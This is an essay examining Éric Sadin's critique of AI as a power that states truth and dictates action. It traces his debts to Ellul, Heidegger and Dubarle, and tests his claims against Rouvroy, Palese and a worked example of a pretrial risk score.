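# Éric Sadin on AI as a Power That States Truth and Dictates Action

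## Éric Sadin and the French criticism of technology

Éric Sadin is a French essayist and philosopher who has published books on digital technology since 2009. He holds that people have given artificial intelligence (AI) systems the authority to say what is true and, on that basis, to tell them what to do. He writes for general readers and contributes to newspapers including *Le Monde*, *Libération* and *Die Zeit*, according to CCCB Lab's *Éric Sadin*, a profile from a cultural centre in Barcelona.

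French news outlets quote Sadin more often than any other critic of Silicon Valley, and none of the others is as outspoken, according to research that Sutherland cites in *Technocritique and its limits* (2025). But English-speaking scholars have hardly noticed him. Sutherland knows of only one earlier substantial discussion, in Mark Hansen's *Feed-Forward* (2015), and it concerns one of Sadin's early books.

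Sadin is well known to Spanish-speaking readers and heavily cited by scholars who write in Spanish. When the Argentine publisher Caja Negra brought out his 2018 book on AI, D'Addario (2020) placed him among the dystopian thinkers gaining ground in Argentina, and noted his remark that history was ending with the general use of AI, not in 1989 as Francis Fukuyama thought. In November 2026 he was in Buenos Aires again. He told Fernández Irusta (2026), in *Éric Sadin*, that God, if he exists, should punish us by making smartphones vanish for 24 hours. He was due to give a free lecture at the University of Chile a few days later.

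### The books

Sadin's French publisher counts ten essays on the subject up to 2025. The main ones are these:

- *Surveillance globale* (2009) is an inquiry into new forms of control.
- *La Société de l'anticipation* (2011) turns to prediction, and to what Sadin calls a "precognitive" web.
- *L'Humanité augmentée* (2013) concerns the "decisional independence" that people give up to lines of code. It won the Hub Prize, a French award for essays on digital matters.
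- *La Vie algorithmique* (2015) contains his first full account of a "regime of truth" built on data. The phrase is Michel Foucault's, for the rules and institutions that settle which statements count as true.
- *La Silicolonisation du monde* (2016) adds a culprit, the economic model and view of life that the world has taken over from Silicon Valley.
- *L'Intelligence artificielle ou l'enjeu du siècle* (2018) introduces "aletheic power", his term for the authority of digital systems to reveal how things really are.
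- *L'Ère de l'individu tyran* (2020) looks from the other end, at what constant use of these technologies does to the people who use them. Sadin finds individuals who think themselves self-sufficient and trust only their own view of things.
- *La Vie spectrale* (2023) extends the analysis to the metaverse and to generative AI, the kind that produces text and images.
- *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* (2025) deals with the period since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, when machines began to take over tasks that had called on people's intellectual and creative faculties.

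*Penser à temps* (L'échappée, 2025), a paperback of his articles and interviews from 2013 to 2025, came out two weeks after the last of these. Three of his earlier books had each sold more than 15,000 copies, according to the publisher's notice for *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* (L'échappée, 2025). Sadin also organised a "counter-summit" in Paris in February 2025, at the same time as the international AI summit that France was hosting.

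Sadin sees one thread in all this. He told Ríos (2022) that systems able to interpret a situation and suggest what to do about it appeared in the early 2010s. They first recommended products, then spread to whole sectors of the economy, and logistics workers now receive signals ordering them to make particular movements. In the same interview, he complained that the public kept worrying about privacy and missed the larger change. This explains why Sadin, who began by writing about surveillance, has had less and less to say about it.

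Sadin writes like a pamphleteer. *El desierto de nosotros mismos* (Sadin, 2026), the Spanish edition of the 2025 book, opens with a fable about nightingales. The birds spend their youth learning to sing from their elders, competing and improving. One morning a few of them announce a device that will compose songs on request. Nearly all the others accept it at once, explaining that it will free their time for other activities, but nobody ever finds out which ones. The fable is good, but it assumes what Sadin needs to show, that birds who use the device lose their song. The critic Thibault Le Texier, whom Sutherland quotes, found him "more declamatory than argumentative". According to Libération (2025), some readers regard him as a prophet of doom and others as a clear-sighted whistle-blower. He has made some good predictions. In 2018 he wrote that chatbots and virtual assistants would become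 almost the only interface between people and the world, which no longer sounds far-fetched. His books are best read as diagnoses that still need testing.

### Techno-critique and the governing machine

The French call the kind of writing Sadin does "techno-critique". The engineer and philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy popularised the word in 1975 as the title of a book series he edited for the publisher Seuil. The historian François Jarrige later used it for *Technocritiques*, a history that runs from the refusal of machines to present-day protest against technoscience. The label covers writers from the eighteenth century onwards who share little beyond a doubt that technical progress is neutral, inevitable or good in itself. Some were Catholics or conservatives, and others were anarchists. French usage also applies the label to Americans such as Neil Postman and Shoshana Zuboff.

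One early French text comes very close to Sadin's subject. On 28 December 1948, *Le Monde* published "Towards the governing machine", an article by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican priest and philosopher trained in logic. It reviewed *Cybernetics*, published two months earlier, in which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener had founded a science of control and communication in animals and machines. Triclot (2010) points out in *La machine à gouverner* that almost no true computers existed anywhere at the time, and that France had none.

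Dubarle saw that the new calculators belonged to a wider family of machines that gather and process information to produce knowledge or a decision. Because economic life and public opinion show some statistical regularity, a machine might collect data on production and markets, allow for the average psychology of the population, and work out what was most likely to happen next. It might also find the best move. Dubarle drew on John von Neumann's mathematical theory of games to argue that if government resembles a game, and if engineers can build a machine that plays decent chess, then a state with a comparable machine would be the best-informed player in every game at once. Anyone who played against it would have to choose between swift ruin and cooperation with its plan, so the state would not need violence to get its way.

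He also explained why this would not happen soon. The rules of human affairs are incomplete, and they change as the players react to the results. The Gallup poll had just failed to predict President Truman's re-election. Dubarle thought the game could become stable enough to compute only if the mass of players were sufficiently unaware of what was going on, or were willing to leave matters to a few privileged leaders. He thought the outcome, a "statistical happiness of the masses", would be worse than hell for any lucid mind.

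Sadin focuses on Dubarle's second condition, willing deference. Marc-Antoine Pencolé draws another parallel in *L'éthique de l'intelligence artificielle à travers les dispositifs et les pouvoirs*, a journal issue edited by Berns, Dilhac and colleagues (2023). Nobody could legitimately contest the governing machine, because any objection would rest on less information than the machine's proposal. Sadin makes much the same complaint about present-day systems, but in his account private companies have built the machine and the state is one of their customers.

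French critics still return to Dubarle's article. *Règne machinal* (2021), by the Grenoble collective Pièces et main d'œuvre, reprinted it during the Covid-19 pandemic and presented the health pass, with its green light for entry and red for refusal, as the governing machine come true. This comparison goes too far, because a pass that checks one fact against one rule does none of the forecasting or strategy that Dubarle described. Dubarle himself also seems to have retreated from his first alarm within two years, and he joined the French circle for cybernetic studies, so the history is not simply one of ignored warnings. Triclot argues that once people stopped seeing the governing machine as a nightmare, it became one of the main ways the French understood what a computer was for, namely the rational management of organisations.

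Pencolé's deeper objection is that this tradition treats the Human and Technique as opposed essences, so its condemnation of Technique is built into its premise. Dubarle wrote at the end of a French quarrel over "machinism" that began in the 1930s. Its best-known pamphlet is *La France contre les robots*, in which the Catholic novelist Georges Bernanos accused a new religion of Technique of replacing politics with the "government of number". Two of their contemporaries did not oppose the Human to Technique in this way. Simone Weil took a job at the Renault works and studied the factory as a material and social environment. The sociologist Georges Friedmann argued that the techniques people have change how they feel and think, so there is no untouched human being to defend. In his first book, Sadin agreed with this criticism and mocked the appeal to a pure humanity sheltered from history as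 naive, but Sutherland shows that his later books make the same appeal.

### Ellul and *la technique*

Jacques Ellul, a sociologist and Protestant theologian, influenced Sadin most. The title of Sadin's 2018 book, which means "Artificial intelligence, or the stake of the century", is modeled on that of Ellul's *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* (1954), known in English as *The Technological Society*.

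Ellul used *la technique* to refer mainly not to machines but to the drive to find the most efficient method in every field, in an office or a school as much as in a factory. The method comes from measurement and calculation. Once someone has found it, the older ways of doing the job look indefensible and people abandon them, along with whatever in them was spontaneous or unsystematic. Each efficient method then requires others that fit it, so *la technique* grows by its own logic and takes the same form everywhere, without anyone having to direct it. People stop asking what the work is for, because the means now determine the ends, and moral or political objections carry no weight against a better result. This is what Ellul meant when he called technique autonomous.

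Ellul also made a religious argument. He thought that technique leaves no mystery or taboo intact and so strips the world of the sacred. But he also thought that people cannot live without the sacred, so they transfer their reverence to technique itself. Sadin does not share Ellul's faith, yet he writes in a similar tone when he describes assistants that speak to their users like a loving mother or a guardian angel.

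A passage in Ellul's later book *The Technological System* (1977) is even closer to Sadin and already contains much of his theory of truth. Ellul wrote that the picture of the world computers give us seems truer to us than the reality we live in. "How can we prove the computer wrong?" he asked. Pointing out a particular error does not help, because people still trust computers in general.

Ellul and Sadin disagree about what drives the process. Ellul thought technique was independent of economics and politics. According to Pizarro Contreras (2021), in *La filosofía de la técnica de Éric Sadin*, one of Sadin's main contributions is to deny this and trace technique back to particular people: the engineers who design the systems, the companies that want to expand, and the politicians who invite them in. Sutherland places Sadin closer to Ellul and finds in his work a single technical principle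 imposed on the whole of society. Sadin's books support both readings. He describes the effects of technology in Ellul's terms, as one logic spreading everywhere, but he blames an industry for them. The difference matters in practice because people can do very little against a process that runs itself, but they can refuse a product, as Sadin wants them to. Perfil's interview with him, *Éric Sadin* (2026), uses as its headline his remark that nobody can be an anti-capitalist, or give up flying, and then use ChatGPT or Claude.

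Other writers have kept closer to Ellul. In *Artificial Intelligence, or the End of Technics*, Azaïs argues that talk of superhuman machines distracts from a plainer process, in which AI breaks human reasoning down into computable tasks and people learn to behave accordingly. Sadin would accept most of that, but he is far more confident than Ellul about what a human being is. He treats free judgment as a natural endowment, whereas Ellul said that we do not understand human beings very well and that nothing we know entitles us to call any part of man inalienable.

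### Shame, confidence and unconcealment

In 1956, the German philosopher Günther Anders offered one explanation for why people hand their judgment over to machines, which he called "Promethean shame". People compare themselves with the things they have made, find themselves inferior, and try to become more like things. Sadin thinks this no longer describes how people feel. In *L'Humanité augmentée*, he replaces shame with faith. He argues that people delegate decisions to machines because they expect a reassuring power that will keep improving their lives, and that they find the experience pleasant.

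The speed with which hundreds of millions of people took up ChatGPT fits this view better than Anders's, but does not prove it, since people may use a convenient tool without any faith in it. Sadin's own explanation has shifted towards convenience. His nightingales of 2025 give up singing because the nest is comfortable, and he traces the habit to two centuries of industrial work and consumer goods, in which people accepted the loss of their skills in exchange for ease. He also says that Silicon Valley starts from the idea that human beings are deficient, and Sutherland observes that this brings back Anders's notion of shame, which Sadin professes to doubt.

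Sadin also draws on Martin Heidegger, though he seldom acknowledges it. We usually call a statement true when it matches the facts. Heidegger thought that before anyone can make a statement about a thing, it must come into view *as* something. He called this unconcealment, and found it in the Greek word for truth, *alētheia*. Technology, for him, is one way in which things come into view. An engineer planning a dam sees a river as a supply of power, while a poet sees it as something else. Heidegger therefore denied that technology is a neutral instrument. As Cataldo Sanguinetti (2026) summarizes his view in *¿Qué diría Heidegger de la inteligencia artificial?*, technology is a way of making the world appear that ends up shaping the person who uses it. Heidegger feared that the technical way of seeing things would crowd out all the others.

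Sadin adopts Heidegger's vocabulary, including the French word *dévoilement* (unveiling), and his fear, though Sutherland notes that Sadin's books rarely refer to Heidegger directly. For Heidegger, unconcealment belongs to a whole age and its way of seeing, not to any device. Sadin instead attributes it to particular systems that examine a situation and state what it really is. His version is cruder, but one can check it by asking which systems have this authority, over whom, and how often people follow them.

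Sadin argues that AI systems have acquired the authority to state the truth about people and situations, and that each truth they state comes with an action to take. He sees a danger in people surrendering their judgment to these systems, whether or not the machines have goals of their own. He attributes this surrender to an economic and ideological programme from Silicon Valley that treats human judgment as defective, and he thinks people can still refuse it.

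## How AI comes to state the truth

Sadin (2018) set out the central idea of his 2018 book in an article for the Argentine newspaper *Página/12* that February. He wrote that the status of digital technologies had changed because some computer systems now had the task of stating the truth, which nobody had imagined for them until recently. He called this power "aletheic" because he takes *alētheia* to mean the way phenomena really are, as opposed to how they appear. A system has aletheic power when people treat it as able to judge reality more reliably than they can and to show them parts of it they had not noticed.

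Sadin writes that computer systems have a vocation to state the truth, then at once corrects himself and says that we give them this vocation. In a passage of the 2018 book that Sutherland translates, the systems have the power to state the "supposedly exact state of things". Aletheic power is therefore a kind of standing that people grant, like that of an expert witness, whose opinion counts because the court has agreed to hear it. Sadin also plays on the word "technology". The Greek *logos* means speech or reasoned account, and technology was once what people said about technique. He thinks technique itself has now begun to speak, and he calls the result a "techno-logos".

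### From storage to verdicts

Computers at first stored texts, sounds and images, and whoever retrieved a file decided what it meant. Their newer role, in the words of the 2018 book, is "automatically disclosing the import of situations of all kinds". In *La inteligencia artificial* (2019), an extract from his book on Silicon Valley, Sadin traces this change to the early 1990s, when expert systems began to assess situations on their own. One of his examples is a program that diagnosed the condition of an aircraft engine during maintenance.

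Data mining came next. Software could now search large bodies of data for correlations between series of facts and reveal things nobody had seen. Sadin gives the example of a loan application. A bank clerk can see from a payslip what the applicant earns today, but the software combines many criteria to project whether the applicant will remain solvent for years, information that isn't in the file.

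These systems also work faster than anyone can check them. Sadin thinks this speed changes how people regard checking, "delegitimizing the specific time of human examination". A person who wants a day to think about a result that took a second to produce looks like an obstacle. Sadin quotes Chris Urmson, then head of Google's driverless car project, who said that the cars could attend to hundreds of objects at once and were never tired, irritable or distracted. Urmson was describing a sensor system, but his comparison makes human drivers look defective.

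Sadin concludes that people accept the outputs of such systems as the truth. He writes in the extract that they no longer regard themselves as the only ones able to judge, and that they defer to a "new instance of truth" that they consider superior. He compares it to the superego, Freud's term for the inner voice that tells a person how to behave.

Sadin's conclusion does not follow from this history, most of which is uncontroversial. X-rays also show what the eye cannot see, and radiologists still disagree about how to read them. Sadin needs evidence about what people believe as well as what machines can do, and he offers little. The extract reports that "certain insurance companies" already considered IBM's medical system Watson better than doctors, but does not name them. Díaz Rodríguez (2020) and Andrada-Zurita (2023), in reviews that both take the Spanish title of the 2018 book, *La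 inteligencia artificial o el desafío del siglo*, complain that Sadin's bibliography is thin and leans on press articles. Sutherland adds that Sadin is remarkably willing to believe what the industry's engineers and entrepreneurs say about their products, despite his contempt for its rhetoric.

Sadin also wavers over whether the systems reveal anything. He uses the word "supposedly" throughout his books, yet he told Carmona (2020), who interviewed him for the Argentine newspaper *Clarín*, that the systems show us states of fact that escape our awareness. If the systems do detect more than we can, deferring to them may be sensible, and he needs another reason to object. He gives one in the *Página/12* article, where he describes the ways of living these systems bring about as an offence against the autonomy of human judgment. On that view, it would be wrong to hand one's judgment over even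 to a system that was always right.

### The four axioms

Sadin had described the mechanisms behind this authority three years earlier, in *La Vie algorithmique*. The book's broader theme is what he calls "digital totalisation". *Por uma teoria ética da técnica* (2015), a Brazilian review, explains this as the steady spread of sensors and algorithms through connected devices, until they mediate people's relations with the world in real time. Sadin argues that a new regime of truth is taking shape in this setting, with four "cardinal axioms".

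These are four operations, and each contains an assumption that someone might dispute. To bring out these assumptions, Pizarro Contreras imagines a nervous speaker who uses a device that reads the audience's faces and reports who is willing to talk.

- **Information gathering.** Cameras record every face in the room. This assumes that whatever matters about the situation leaves a trace that a sensor can pick up.
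- **Real-time analysis.** The software reads the faces while the speaker is still talking. This assumes that a judgment now is worth more than a better one tomorrow.
- **Detection of significant correlations.** In earlier recordings, people who smiled were more often willing to talk. This assumes that a regularity will do in place of a reason.
- **Automated interpretation.** The device reports that the man in the third row does not want to talk. This assumes that a correlation has a plain meaning, which nobody needs to think about.

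The man in the third row is enjoying himself but rarely shows it. The speaker avoids him, and he loses the chance of a conversation. The camera correctly recorded that he was not smiling, and the correlation may well hold for most people. The error was in the interpretation, which treated a fact about faces in general as a fact about him. Sadin does not rank his axioms, but the fourth, interpretation, is the most important to his theory because it turns the pattern produced by the other three into a statement about a particular person.

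Pizarro Contreras pairs aletheic power with another of Sadin's notions, "kairos-power", from the Greek for the opportune moment. This is a system's ability to respond at once to whatever happens, including its own failures. If a viewer dislikes a video YouTube suggests, the next suggestions improve. A human adviser who is often wrong loses credibility, but users of such a system experience each mistake as the start of a better service. This may help explain why, as Ellul noticed in 1977, particular errors do not shake people's trust in computers. However, a system can improve this way only if it gets feedback showing that it was wrong, and a bank that turns down a good borrower never learns that he would have repaid the loan.

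### Friendly voices and impersonal numbers

Sadin thinks that the design of AI systems, which he calls "anthropomorphic" in two senses, also encourages people to believe them. One sense concerns the machinery, which engineers model on the brain. Arroyo (2025), in *Éric Sadin y la Inteligencia artificial como desafío mayor de la contemporaneidad*, lists three ways in which Sadin qualifies the resemblance: engineers mean the copy to be faster and more reliable than the original, it covers only particular tasks, and it can act on its own conclusions. Sadin told Carmona that describing AI as brain-like is an abuse of language. Words such as "synaptic chips" and "neuronal processes" make it seem natural for AI to take over from human intelligence, although in his view AI does not replicate that intelligence even in part.

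The other sense concerns the interface, the part of the system that the user meets. Sadin found it striking that machines began to speak just as people began to expect the truth from them. In a passage quoted in Ramírez Figueroa's review of the book for the *Revista de Filosofía*, he writes that smart speakers, chatbots and digital assistants take on appearances that make them seem close and devoted to us. Their authority does not frighten users, who relax and stop thinking of the assistant as something a company made for its own purposes. Sutherland points out that this can become a vicious circle, because an assistant that seems to know everything reminds users how little they know, which gives them another reason to rely on it.

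In *La Vie spectrale*, Sadin compares such assistants to the ghost in *Hamlet*. Arroyo explains that the ghost tells Hamlet the truth about his father's death, which others have kept from him, and that this truth drives him to act. The comparison fits the theory well because the ghost both reveals a truth and tells Hamlet what to do. But Hamlet worries that the ghost may be a devil, so he has a troupe of actors perform a similar murder and watches his uncle's reaction. Sadin's argument works only if people act on what the assistants tell them without checking it first.

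Some research addresses why people might accept what AI tells them. Rosario Palese's *Artificial Truth* (2026), a theoretical article by a sociologist at the University of Salamanca, brings together several studies. Conversational interfaces lead people to apply the habits of ordinary conversation and so credit the system with intentions or expertise. Because the exchange feels clear, these interfaces also blur the difference between following an answer and knowing how the system arrived at it. These findings support Sadin's account of the mechanism, but they do not establish how far people accept what they are told.

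Sadin's comparison of the assistant to a loving mother is less convincing. Sutherland cites the scholar Thao Phan, who likens these devices to domestic servants, and people do not usually treat a servant's word as authoritative. Many of the systems that worry Sadin most, such as credit scores, also have no personality. Pizarro Contreras attributes the authority of a credit score to the prestige of numbers, the belief that anything quantitative must be true. People may therefore trust an assistant because it seems to know them personally, but trust a score because it seems impersonal. Sadin does not separate these two sources of trust, though a warning that might make someone more careful with a chatbot would do little to make a loan officer more careful with a credit score.

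### Truth and accuracy

A system can have either accuracy or aletheic power without the other. In his interview with Carmona, Sadin distinguished exactness, which purports to reproduce an objective state of affairs, from truth, which we are called on to adjust to through concrete acts simply because someone has stated it. He writes in the 2018 book that every stated truth hides a "performative" dimension. Philosophers call an utterance performative when saying it carries out an act, as when a registrar pronounces a couple married.

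On this definition, a navigation app has aletheic power as long as drivers follow it, even if it sends them down a flooded lane. An excellent forecast has none if everyone ignores it. Higher accuracy in medical AI would not refute Sadin's claim, because the claim is about how people receive the diagnosis.

The idea that truth dictates action fails as a general theory of truth, because some truths, such as the fact that Jupiter has more moons than Mars, don't require anyone to act. Díaz Rodríguez calls Sadin's idea of truth as correspondence with the facts very crude. Sadin also uses the word inconsistently, in at least three senses: the unveiling of something hidden, a match with the facts, and a statement that people must act on. The third sense is the most useful. It describes fairly well how a verdict works in a bank, a clinic or a court, where people ask for a finding because they have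 to do something next.

### Foucault's regimes of truth

Foucault had already tied truth to power in this way. In his definition, which *Artificial Truth* quotes, the rules of a regime of truth also attach "specific effects of power" to whatever counts as true. But he thought every society has such a regime. Living under one is not bad in itself. A court that admits some kinds of evidence and excludes others, for example, is part of a regime of truth.

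Foucault also looked at whole arrangements of people, rules and things. Palese does the same for content moderation on social media, which combines machine-learning models with written guidelines, outsourced workers, reports from users and national laws. A similar study of credit scoring would cover the bank's procedures as much as the software. Sadin names many of the interests involved, but he explains why people believe a result mainly by pointing to the system and its qualities.

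Sadin also thinks that the data-based regime of truth is worse than any before it. Ramírez Figueroa summarises the 2018 book's history of truth, which runs from divine revelation, Plato and Aristotle through the scholastics and Descartes to Jacques Derrida and Jean Baudrillard, who regarded truth itself as a tyranny to escape. Sadin argues that people could oppose, evade or distrust all these conceptions, whereas algorithmic truth comes with such undisputed power that no opposition seems possible. *Ainsi naquit la vérité artificielle*, a French review published at the same time as the book, treats this as the most interesting point. The new regime tends to replace every older way of revealing reality, whether religious, philosophical, poetic or guesswork.

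Sadin's history makes the past seem freer than it was. Someone on trial for heresy could not escape punishment simply by distrusting revealed truth. Ramírez Figueroa also notes that Sadin never directly asks what becomes of the sciences. Scientists use AI systems heavily but still have their own procedures for deciding what to believe. Sutherland complains that, across his books, Sadin uses phrases such as "never before in history" so often, and about so many different things, that it becomes hard to tell what is new.

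### Algorithmic governmentality

The Belgian philosophers Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns call their rival account of the same systems "algorithmic governmentality". Foucault used "governmentality" for the many ways of steering people's conduct, including laws and commands. Rouvroy and Berns describe a way of steering that doesn't require anyone to believe anything. Data systems collect the traces people leave without thinking, sort them by correlation into profiles, and then change what each person encounters, such as the price of a ticket or the next item in a feed. The correlations predict behaviour without describing or explaining it. The process never addresses a person who might reflect on it and answer back.

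*Artificial Truth* contrasts this with the schools, barracks and prisons that Foucault studied, which worked by getting people to internalize a norm. A platform directs attention, rewards some kinds of expression and lets others go unnoticed, but it seldom forbids anything.

Rouvroy and Berns have also written of a "digital regime of truth", so their vocabulary overlaps with Sadin's. But when Rouvroy returned to the phrase with the philosopher Bernard Stiegler in *Le régime de vérité numérique* (Rouvroy and Stiegler, 2015), she asked whether Foucault's notion applies to the digital at all. She worried about a crisis of representation. A critic can compare a map or a theory with the world it represents and find it wrong. But big data seem to be the world itself, recorded directly and free of anyone's point of view, which leaves a critic nothing to compare them with.

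Sadin and Rouvroy both fear that people will lose the ability to object, but for different reasons. In Sadin's account people defer to a statement they hear, while in Rouvroy's there is no statement to object to. Rouvroy's concept of algorithmic governmentality fits a feed that quietly reorders itself, because its users may have no opinion about it. Sadin's concept of aletheic power fits a score on a judge's desk, because the judge has to decide what to make of it. Some of Sadin's own examples fit Rouvroy's account better. A warehouse worker who receives a signal to move to the next shelf can obey it to keep the job, without accepting anything as true.

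### Palese's Artificial Truth

Palese's article comes closer to Sadin. Palese uses the term "Artificial Truth" to describe how societies increasingly delegate the checking of truth claims to private algorithmic systems whose workings they can only partly see. Palese attributes this to three changes. On social platforms, credibility now comes from popularity and apparent sincerity rather than from qualifications and institutions. Generative models produce what Palese calls "synthetic truth", statements that people accept because they are fluent and plausible. Automated fact-checking turns the question of whether a claim is true into a calculation, which Palese calls "computational veridiction".

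Fact-checking software is unusual because it explicitly rates claims as "true" or "false", or gives them a credibility score or a ranking. It learns to do this from a large set of claims that people have already labelled. Engineers call these labels the "ground truth". Palese shows how much human judgment goes into them. Organisations such as Snopes and PolitiFact supply some of the labels, and paid annotators supply others, often in a hurry and for little money. People also have to decide which sources count and what to do when annotators disagree. The software's verdicts therefore start out as the opinions of particular people, whose names the user doesn't see.

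This adds to Sadin's account, since he says much more about how people receive a verdict than about where it comes from. Palese is also more cautious, presenting Artificial Truth as a tendency that may take different forms on different platforms and calling for empirical work to find out whether it does. The article also cites evidence that sealed "echo chambers" are rarer than people think. But its scope is narrower, as it deals mainly with public debate, while Sadin is at least as interested in decisions about individuals.

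### Probabilities and a risk score

People who build these systems will object that the systems output probabilities rather than state truths. *The notion of truth put to the test by artificial intelligence* (2025), an article in the journal *Semiotica*, similarly argues that machine-generated sentences are neither true nor false in the way that human statements are, because a machine cannot anchor itself in reality through perception.

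Sadin writes in the 2018 book that the software's results have a truth value "insofar as corresponding actions must then be initiated." It does not matter to him that the software attaches a percentage to its answer, so long as people have to act as if the answer were settled.

The 2018 book mentions programs that calculate how likely a defendant is to offend. Suppose such a program gives a man awaiting trial a score of 0.6 (the figures are invented). If the program is well calibrated, about 60 of every 100 people in the records with this score were arrested again within two years. Arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. The score describes a group, so we cannot tell from it whether this man belongs with the 60 or the 40. Such figures measure how well certain features matched certain labels in the training data, and they create an illusion of precision,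 as Palese remarks about the confidence scores of fact-checking software.

The judge may take the score to mean that the man is dangerous. The judge would then be mistaking arrest for offending, and a frequency in a group for a trait of one person. The speaker's device made the same mistake about the man in the third row.

The judge still has to decide what to do, and the score cannot settle that. Let *p* be the probability of a new arrest. Let *W* be the harm of detaining someone who would have stayed out of trouble, and *R* the harm of releasing someone who would not. Detaining the man has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *W*, and releasing him has an expected harm of *p* × *R*. Detention does less harm when

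*p* > *W* / (*W* + *R*).

Suppose the man's score is 0.6. If the two harms are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5 and he stays in jail. If wrongful detention is four times as bad as the other harm, the threshold is 0.8 and he goes home. The difference comes entirely from a moral judgment about how bad one harm is compared with the other.

In practice a court may never see this calculation. Someone sets the threshold in advance, and the judge receives a form with the words "high risk", which presents a probability as the truth. The form omits the 40 people in 100 who would not have been arrested again, and the moral judgment involved in setting the threshold. The label is also very hard to refute, because a man in a cell cannot show that he would have kept out of trouble. People who are wrongly labelled and jailed therefore do not appear in the program's record of errors.

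The objection is therefore correct about the software, but Sadin is largely right that its estimates can later be treated as findings. That change takes place in an office procedure, which someone designed and could redesign so that the form prints the score, the margin of error and the threshold. Palese observes that such systems mostly produce single figures and seldom show how uncertain they are. Sadin writes that the openness of reality "requires uncertainty and an always maintained persistence of doubt". If people read the score as a probability, they would keep some of that doubt.

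His criterion is still too broad. People act on probabilities all the time without mistaking them for truths. Someone who hears that there is a 60 per cent chance of rain may take an umbrella without believing that it will rain. Sadin's wording also varies. He told Carmona that a result has truth value insofar as we *need* to act on it at once. A few weeks later he told Kukso (2020), of the newspaper *La Nación*, that it has truth value insofar as people *do* take measures because of it. This second version is looser and would make every weather forecast an aletheic power, though the difference in wording may be due to the translations.

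The judge differs from the person with the umbrella when the size of the doubt no longer affects her decision. If she would release the man at 0.55 and detain him at 0.95, and might change her mind after hearing from his employer, she is using an estimate. If she signs whatever the form recommends, she is treating it as the truth, even if she would call it a probability when asked. Research that Palese cites on "automation bias" suggests that this is a real danger even among trained professionals, who anchor their judgments on an AI system's output and keep relying on it despite warning signs.

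## How a stated truth becomes an order

Sadin holds that a system with the authority to say what is true also tells people what to do about it. He calls this its "power of injunction". In a 2019 interview with Franc-Maçonnerie Magazine, *Éric Sadin : l’intelligence artificielle, un antihumanisme ?*, he summed it up as telling people to do this rather than that. He told Carmona that technique had taken an "imperative turn", and that people would come to receive more instructions from machines than they gave to them.

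In his 2018 book, Sadin traces this turn to the Second World War. He writes that the American engineers Eckert and Mauchly designed a machine for the military that combined ballistic and weather data and signalled, in real time, when to fire. In his account, an officer who had previously used such information to choose the moment himself now waited for the signal. Sadin has the history wrong. The US Army wanted Eckert and Mauchly's computer, ENIAC, to calculate firing tables, the printed charts that gunners consulted, and the two men finished it only after the war. Anti-aircraft predictors did direct guns in real time, by tracking a plane and working out where to aim. Norbert Wiener's wartime research on that problem led him to cybernetics.

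A gunner who took his aim from a predictor was nonetheless in the position Sadin describes. His obligation to fire came from the army, which would have punished him for ignoring the predictor. Sadin's examples from civilian life also raise the question of where the obligation comes from.

### The three levels

Sadin distinguished three degrees of injunction in his article of February 2018, and has repeated most of the scheme in interviews since.

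- **Incentive.** A digital assistant recommends a diet, or a fitness app suggests a food supplement. The user is free to ignore it.
- **Prescriptive.** Software assesses a loan application, or a recruitment program selects the candidates. Someone at the bank or the firm could still decide otherwise, but the verdict largely settles the matter.
- **Coercive.** A system at work dictates the movements that employees have to make.

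Two years earlier, in his book on Silicon Valley, Sadin had sorted AI systems by what they could do. Some interpret a situation, as credit software does. Others suggest an action, such as ordering from one subcontractor rather than another. The most independent systems act without human approval, as trading programs do when they buy and sell securities at high speed.

The later scale instead measures how much freedom a system leaves to the people around it. A trading program gives nobody an order, because no person has to carry out the trade. A warehouse headset may run on simple software, but it belongs at the coercive level because a worker has to follow its instructions.

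His examples also differ in who receives the instruction. The user of a fitness app gets the advice and lives with the result. When a bank assesses a loan, the clerk gets the instruction and the applicant lives with the result, often without seeing the score. Cortes (2020) introduced Sadin's book to readers of *El País* with a job applicant who failed a test taken on a phone, never met anyone from the company and was not told to do anything. The philosopher Roger-Pol Droit, in *Ainsi naquit la vérité artificielle*, names banks, hospitals, security services and recruitment firms as the places where AI first makes people act. Staff in all these organisations make decisions about other people, so when they obey the system, someone else often suffers from its mistakes.

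### Kairos-power

Advice is more likely to work if it comes when a person is ready to act on it. Sadin's kairos-power includes this timing as well as the quick correction of mistakes. In the 2018 book he contrasts it with older kinds of power, which relied on authority, coercion and fear to make people do what they otherwise would not. A company with kairos-power works through what people already want. It has to know a great deal about them and be present all day, because the right moment might come at any time. Sadin thinks Google was the first to understand this, in the early 2000s.

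In the extract from the Silicon Valley book, Sadin had already imagined how this might work in a driverless car. The car reads its passengers' faces, estimates their physical and mental state and perhaps listens to their conversation. If they seem tired, it proposes a stop at the nearest pharmacy, or at a hotel or restaurant that suits their profile. It might also suggest meeting someone nearby. He compares the car to the jolly organiser at a holiday club. These are proposals rather than orders, but each comes when accepting is easier than thinking of something else. Sadin told Carmona that companies would compete to be present at such moments, each trying to extend its "spectral empire" at the expense of the others.

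Pizarro Contreras, reviewing the 2018 book, takes kairos-power to mean that people have hardly any room to act or think against what the system has predicted, and that any remaining deviation should shrink towards zero as the algorithms improve. This conflates prediction with influence. A café can correctly predict that a customer will order the same coffee every morning without restricting his choice. It influences him only if a prompt from the café leads him to buy something he would not otherwise have bought. Companies can measure that influence by withholding the prompt from a random half of their customers and comparing the two groups. The rate of correct predictions does not measure this difference, and Sadin offers no figures for it.

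According to Díaz Rodríguez, Sadin also claims that influence has replaced control. On this view, China's social credit system, with its scores and penalties, would give way to systems that shape actions beforehand. But this claim does not fit Sadin's own scheme, whose coercive level consists of control in the old sense. The warehouse system combines such control with the timing of kairos-power, since the worker receives each instruction at the moment he has to carry it out.

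### The automated invisible hand

Adam Smith used the phrase "invisible hand" to describe how people pursuing their own interests can serve a common end that none of them intended. Economists usually explain this through prices. When bread becomes scarce, its price rises, bakers bake more, and some customers buy less, without anyone telling them to.

Sadin writes of an "automated invisible hand" in a world that runs on feedback. Systems record the smallest events, analyse them for some useful or profitable purpose, and use each finding to prompt an action. The action produces new data, and the process repeats. Pizarro Contreras explains that the systems constantly compare employees, suppliers, goods and raw materials, looking for correlations that a human analyst would miss. The results keep all of them moving around the economy. A supplier who falls slightly behind a rival on some combination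 of measures may lose an order without learning why.

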